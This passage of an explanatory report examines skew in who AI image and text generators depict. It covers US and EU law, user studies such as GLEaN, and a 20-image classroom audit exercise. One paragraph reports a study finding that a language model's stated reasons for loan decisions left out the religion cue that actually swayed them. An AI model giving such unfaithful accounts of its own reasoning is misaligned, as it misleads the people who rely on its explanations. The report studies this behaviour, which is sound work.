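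Clues like these are called *proxies*. Mucher and colleagues think an audit based on them looks like evidence of bias, whereas an audit that only counts races could look like a campaign for racial balancing. Their audit reports the gap without setting a target, so the school has to decide what is fair. They compare this with two recent court decisions about online platforms. In one, a court objected to a California rule requiring companies to assess whether their content could harm children. In the other, a court declined to block a Texas rule requiring platforms to disclose how they use algorithms. A requirement to publish measurements is closer to the Texas rule.

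The argument is careful, but it is the researchers' own and relies on analogy. Even with the proxies, the audit still classifies by race, because a program assigns a race to every generated face. The constitutional limits apply to public bodies. A private company that chooses equal shares for its own generator is not balancing races for the government, and nobody is compelling its speech.

### The federal purchasing order

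The US government has taken the opposite approach to altered shares. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. *Truth-seeking* requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and prioritise historical accuracy. *Ideological neutrality* bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as one such ideology.

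The order's own examples include a model that changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures, which matches the complaints about Gemini in 2024. But the order defines the models it covers by their ability to answer in natural language. A chatbot that also makes pictures fits that definition, while a program that only makes pictures may not.

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to put the two principles into their contracts. It also told them to ask sellers for documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies, and for a way users can report outputs that break the principles.

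The order sets no demographic shares. For a prompt with a factual answer, such as a senator in 1850, its requirement of historical accuracy is clear and testable. For "a surgeon", it doesn't specify whether neutral output should match the American workforce, match the world's surgeons or be whatever the model produces without adjustment. Labour statistics would be the easiest target to defend as truthful. A hidden rule for equal shares would be the riskiest, because the order exempts judgements that the user asked for or can readily see. A seller could therefore reduce the risk by letting the user choose the shares.

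### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't require generated people to match any population. Its most specific rules on bias apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of these systems have to examine the training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent those biases. An ordinary image generator isn't classed as high-risk, but a system that uses a language model to rank CVs for an employer could be.

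The Act requires developers of the generators themselves to mark outputs so that software can recognise them as artificial. These marks help people trace where a picture came from, but they don't correct its skew. AlDahoul and colleagues' results suggest that a visible label would do little to protect viewers from that skew either. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess and reduce serious risks to society, including risks to fundamental rights, but the Act sets no target shares for representation.

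Europe's older equality laws protect people who apply for jobs or buy services, and they apply to pictures only in limited ways. The EU directive on equal treatment of women and men in goods and services expressly excludes the content of media and advertising. A company that showed only male surgeons in its advertisements wouldn't break that directive, though national advertising rules might still apply. It would break EU employment law if it refused to hire a female surgeon because of her sex.

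## Teaching people to read generated images and text

Generators will probably keep producing skewed outputs, and many users already know in principle that this happens. In a survey of 100 students for *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), 89% agreed that AI can be biased, but fewer than half could confirm that they had experienced it themselves. This is unsurprising because a skew in who appears is visible only across many outputs, and people usually look at one or two.

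### What a user needs to know

A set of realistic pictures of surgeons can still show some groups too often or too rarely, so a plausible picture isn't evidence of what surgeons are like. The system supplies any trait the prompt leaves out, such as the surgeon's race in a picture or the surgeon's gender in a story that uses "he".

Asking the chatbot why it made the surgeon a man doesn't help much, because the answer is also generated text. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven language models' stated reasoning matched what changed their decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. In one test, they varied a sentence about religion in 2,500 loan applications and left the finances the same. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the sentence changed the decision,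 the model cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of its responses. For one pair of applications, it called the same debts disqualifying in one answer and acceptable in the other.

Those tests were about decisions, but there is no obvious reason to trust a chatbot's explanation of a picture more. Running the prompt another 20 times gives better evidence than the chatbot's explanation does.

### GLEaN: one face from a thousand images

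In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) developed a way to show a generator's default depiction to people who don't read statistics. They gave SDXL 40 short prompts, such as "a doctor" and "a felon", and generated more than 1,000 images for each. A program discarded images without a clear, front-facing face and lined up the eyes in the rest. It then blended each prompt's remaining images into one portrait by taking the median colour of each pixel.

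A classifier labelled only six of the 40 portraits as women: the nurse, pharmacist, receptionist, social worker, orphan and "elite". On the ten-tone Monk scale, the doctor's skin was tone 5, while all six portraits for criminal prompts were tone 8 or 9.

The researchers then surveyed 291 Americans, chosen to represent the country by sex, age, race and political affiliation. They randomly assigned 150 to see the portraits and 141 to see a table with the gender shares and average skin tone for each prompt. All results below except the time are on a five-point scale.

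| Outcome | Portraits | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking | 56 seconds | 83 seconds |
| Change in belief that AI treats groups equally | −0.64 | −0.85 |
| Change in trust in AI outputs | −0.42 | −0.60 |
| Could explain the patterns to someone else | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| Format communicates clearly | 3.87 | 4.11 |
| Would share it with others | 3.20 | 3.55 |

Only the difference in time was statistically significant at the researchers' 1% threshold. Ding and colleagues conclude that the portraits communicate bias as effectively as the table and in a third less time. "Nearly as effective" would be safer, because most of the other differences favour the table. The table lowered trust by 0.18 points more than the portraits, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.37. People may also have spent less time on the portraits because there was less to read.

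Both groups correctly reported darker skin for criminal roles and lighter skin for white-collar ones. But Ding and colleagues acknowledge that someone who already expected those stereotypes could have answered correctly without looking closely. Adding a few prompts whose images contradict the stereotype would test whether people had read the portraits. The survey measured beliefs immediately afterwards, so it can't show whether the changes lasted.

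Republicans who saw the portraits found the patterns more concerning than those who saw the table (3.90 versus 3.02). According to the *GLEaN* supplement, this was one of two significant results among 114 tests of whether the format affected some groups differently. Chance alone would produce about one significant result, so the finding needs to be replicated.

The main risk is that a blended face hides variety. For example, a pixel beside the neck is dark if the person has long hair and light if not, so the median is light whether 60 or 95 out of 100 people have short hair. Viewers therefore can't tell a modest majority from a near-total one by looking at the portrait, and they may assume that every image looked like it. Ding and colleagues also warn that portraits shared without an explanation could reinforce the stereotypes they are meant to expose. Printing the share of images with each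 feature and a random selection of the original images beside each portrait would reduce both risks.

### An exercise with 20 images

Some teaching materials stop at a single picture. A quiz in Oak National Academy's *Understanding image generators* tells pupils to look at the image, check it for bias, refine the prompt if needed and then share the image. That can catch an offensive picture but not a skew. At the other extreme, CUNY's *AI Image Generation Study Assignment* has groups of college students generate 100 images for each of three search terms, which is good practice but takes much longer. Twenty images fit into one lesson or a short newsroom session:

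1. Write down a published reference figure before generating anything. Women were 25.9% of American surgeons in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so 20 surgeons should include about five women.
2. Run "a portrait of a surgeon" 20 times, in a new chat each time. Keep every image, and note the tool and the date.
3. Have two people label each image "woman", "man" or "can't tell" without seeing each other's answers.
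4. Compare the labels. Count any disputed images first as men and then as women.
5. Look up both counts in the table.

| Women in 20 images | Compared with US surgeons (25.9%) | Compared with an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Too few | Too few |
| 2–5 | Compatible | Too few |
| 6–9 | Compatible | Compatible |
| 10–14 | Too many | Compatible |
| 15–20 | Too many | Too many |

A share is "compatible" with the observed count if a generator with exactly that share would produce a count at least as extreme, in the same direction, more than 2.5% of the time.

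Suppose both people see a woman in two images and a man in 16, and disagree about two surgeons in masks. The number of women is then between two and four. Even two is compatible with the workforce figure, although it looks biased. A generator that matched American surgeons exactly would show two or fewer women in about 8% of sets of 20 images. Two women in 20 is a share of 10%, and the usual margin of error for that share is 13 points, which would extend the range below zero. A more exact method puts the true share between about 1% and 32%.

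The pair can conclude that the generator shows fewer women for this prompt than an even split would, but they can't tell whether its share of women is lower than the workforce's or matches it. Even if the generator showed women only 10% of the time, 61% of sets of 20 would include at least two women, so the exercise would usually miss that bias.

Twenty pictures of firefighters that all show men don't prove that a generator is biased. Only 5.1% of American firefighters are women, so a generator that matched this figure would show 20 men in a row about 35% of the time.

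Pooling the images makes the estimate much more precise. If ten pairs use the same prompt and tool and find 20 women in 200 images, the share is still 10%, but the margin of error is about 4 points, so the shortfall from 25.9% is clear. Picking out the most extreme result makes a false finding more likely. If 25 pairs each test a generator that matches the surgeon figure perfectly, there is about a 62% chance that at least one pair will find "too few" or "too many" women. A newsroom that tries 25 occupations and reports only the worst one has the same problem.

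Twenty images show even less about small groups. A group that makes up 6% of a profession would be missing from 29% of such sets by chance. The result also applies only to the wording and tool tested. In *Resource Collection*, a set of materials for teachers, Preet and Mohanty (2026) report that ChatGPT and Copilot gave opposite results for "teacher" in their students' audit. The students advised never trusting a single AI tool.

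For text, the class can request 20 short stories about a surgeon and add "not stated" to the labels.

### Do lessons and warnings work?

People seem to learn more from seeing skewed results than from seeing skewed training data. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) found that people used a system's performance to judge whether it was racially biased, and largely missed the skew in the pictures it was trained on. This is a reason to prefer exercises with outputs to lessons about datasets.

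In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked 17 teenagers to make an image generator, an image search and a search bar produce something wrong or harmful. After a 15-minute lesson on bias, the teenagers tried again. The share of their inputs that concerned identity, such as race, gender or particular occupations, rose from 11.4% to 48.4%. Harmful bias rose from 34.5% to 69.7% of the problems they identified. The study had no control group, and the lesson's examples, such as image results for "secretary", may simply have suggested what to type. One girl also judged a single picture of a white male entrepreneur potentially harmful, but one picture can't show whether the results are skewed overall.

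A controlled experiment gives better evidence that a short lesson can change choices. In *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 103 people rated how likely they would be to use generated pictures of disabled people in a presentation, then rated the pictures again. Between the two ratings, some read a one-page guide to stereotypes, some saw an AI system's comments on each picture, some did both and some did neither. Among those who read only the guide, the average rating for stereotyped pictures fell from 3.8 to 3.2 on a seven-point scale. The AI comments had no significant effect.

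The guide didn't significantly change how well people thought the pictures represented disability, and it made them less confident in their judgement. Mack and colleagues suggest that people had been more confident before they understood how complicated the subject was. Some participants recognised a stereotype but were still willing to use the picture because they wanted the person to "look" disabled.

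In *Prompt Coaching for Inclusiveness*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a tool that comments on a prompt before making the image and suggests more inclusive wording. Among 344 participants, those who used it reported more awareness of bias, more confidence in their prompts and more frustration with the system than those who had no coaching. Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* (2026) mentions that the tool issued a warning about "a cute toad". The benefits are self-reported, so they don't show that people became better at spotting bias or that their images were less stereotyped.

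A general warning about AI bias may not stop it from influencing people. In two experiments with 2,582 people, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* found that biased autocomplete suggestions moved writers' opinions towards the AI's position. Most participants didn't notice the bias, and warning them before or after they wrote didn't reduce the shift in their opinions.

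These studies show that teaching can change what people look for and which pictures they say they would use. None of them tested whether people stop treating pictures as evidence about a population. A direct test would teach half the participants, show everyone a skewed set of surgeon pictures, and compare their estimates of the share of surgeons who are women with the published figure. It should also include a set that matches the workforce, in case the lesson makes people distrust representative pictures too. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) notes that training people in a related skill, spotting generated images, often makes them doubt real ones too.

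### What the European and OECD framework asks of pupils

On 18 June 2026, the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, presented the final AILit Framework for primary and secondary schools. It lists 19 competences, each with basic, intermediate and advanced levels. Several are relevant here:

- **Checking outputs.** Pupils decide whether to accept, revise or reject an output, and at the advanced level they justify the decision.
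- **Explaining bias.** They learn how biased data or design choices can lead to unfair results for certain groups.
- **Describing AI accurately.** They practise explaining what a system does without attributing human traits to it.
- **Testing systems.** They evaluate a system against defined criteria, and at the advanced level they design the criteria themselves and compare results across different inputs and users.

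Rowe (2026) explains in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* that the framework covers bias and fairness across all its areas instead of in a separate topic. However, none of the classroom scenarios for the 19 competences has pupils run one prompt many times and compare the results with a real population. In the closest scenario, pupils generate one image for a theme such as "hope" and explain how their prompt shaped it. The 20-image exercise would fit well in the framework under testing systems.

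Schools don't have to follow the AI Literacy Framework, which the European Commission describes as a common reference they can adapt. It may still influence what they teach, because the Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners for the age of artificial intelligence* links it to the media and AI literacy assessment in PISA 2029, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds.

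### Choices for people who publish images

An editor who needs one picture of a surgeon can decide who appears by stating the sex, age and race in the prompt, though a single picture can't be representative. Over a series, the editor can match these choices to a published figure. If a magazine plans 12 pictures of American surgeons, showing three women and nine men would be close to the proportions in the workforce. Stating traits doesn't guarantee a good portrayal, though. In a smaller study by Mack and colleagues, people who had identified a stereotype often struggled to write a prompt that removed it.

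Editors should also regularly count who appears in everything they have published on a subject. Sampling error doesn't matter here because the count covers all the published work. Twenty male firefighters in a row may be weak evidence about the generator, but if those are the only firefighters a magazine has printed, it has shown its readers no female firefighters.

A photograph of the people in a story is usually a better choice than a generated image when those people are real. A generated face doesn't show a real person, and people tend to rate it as more attractive than a photographed one. Alvero and colleagues also found that people who had seen generated faces gave real job candidates lower ratings afterwards than people who hadn't seen them did. Stock photographs are skewed too, so an editor who switches to them still needs to count who appears in them.
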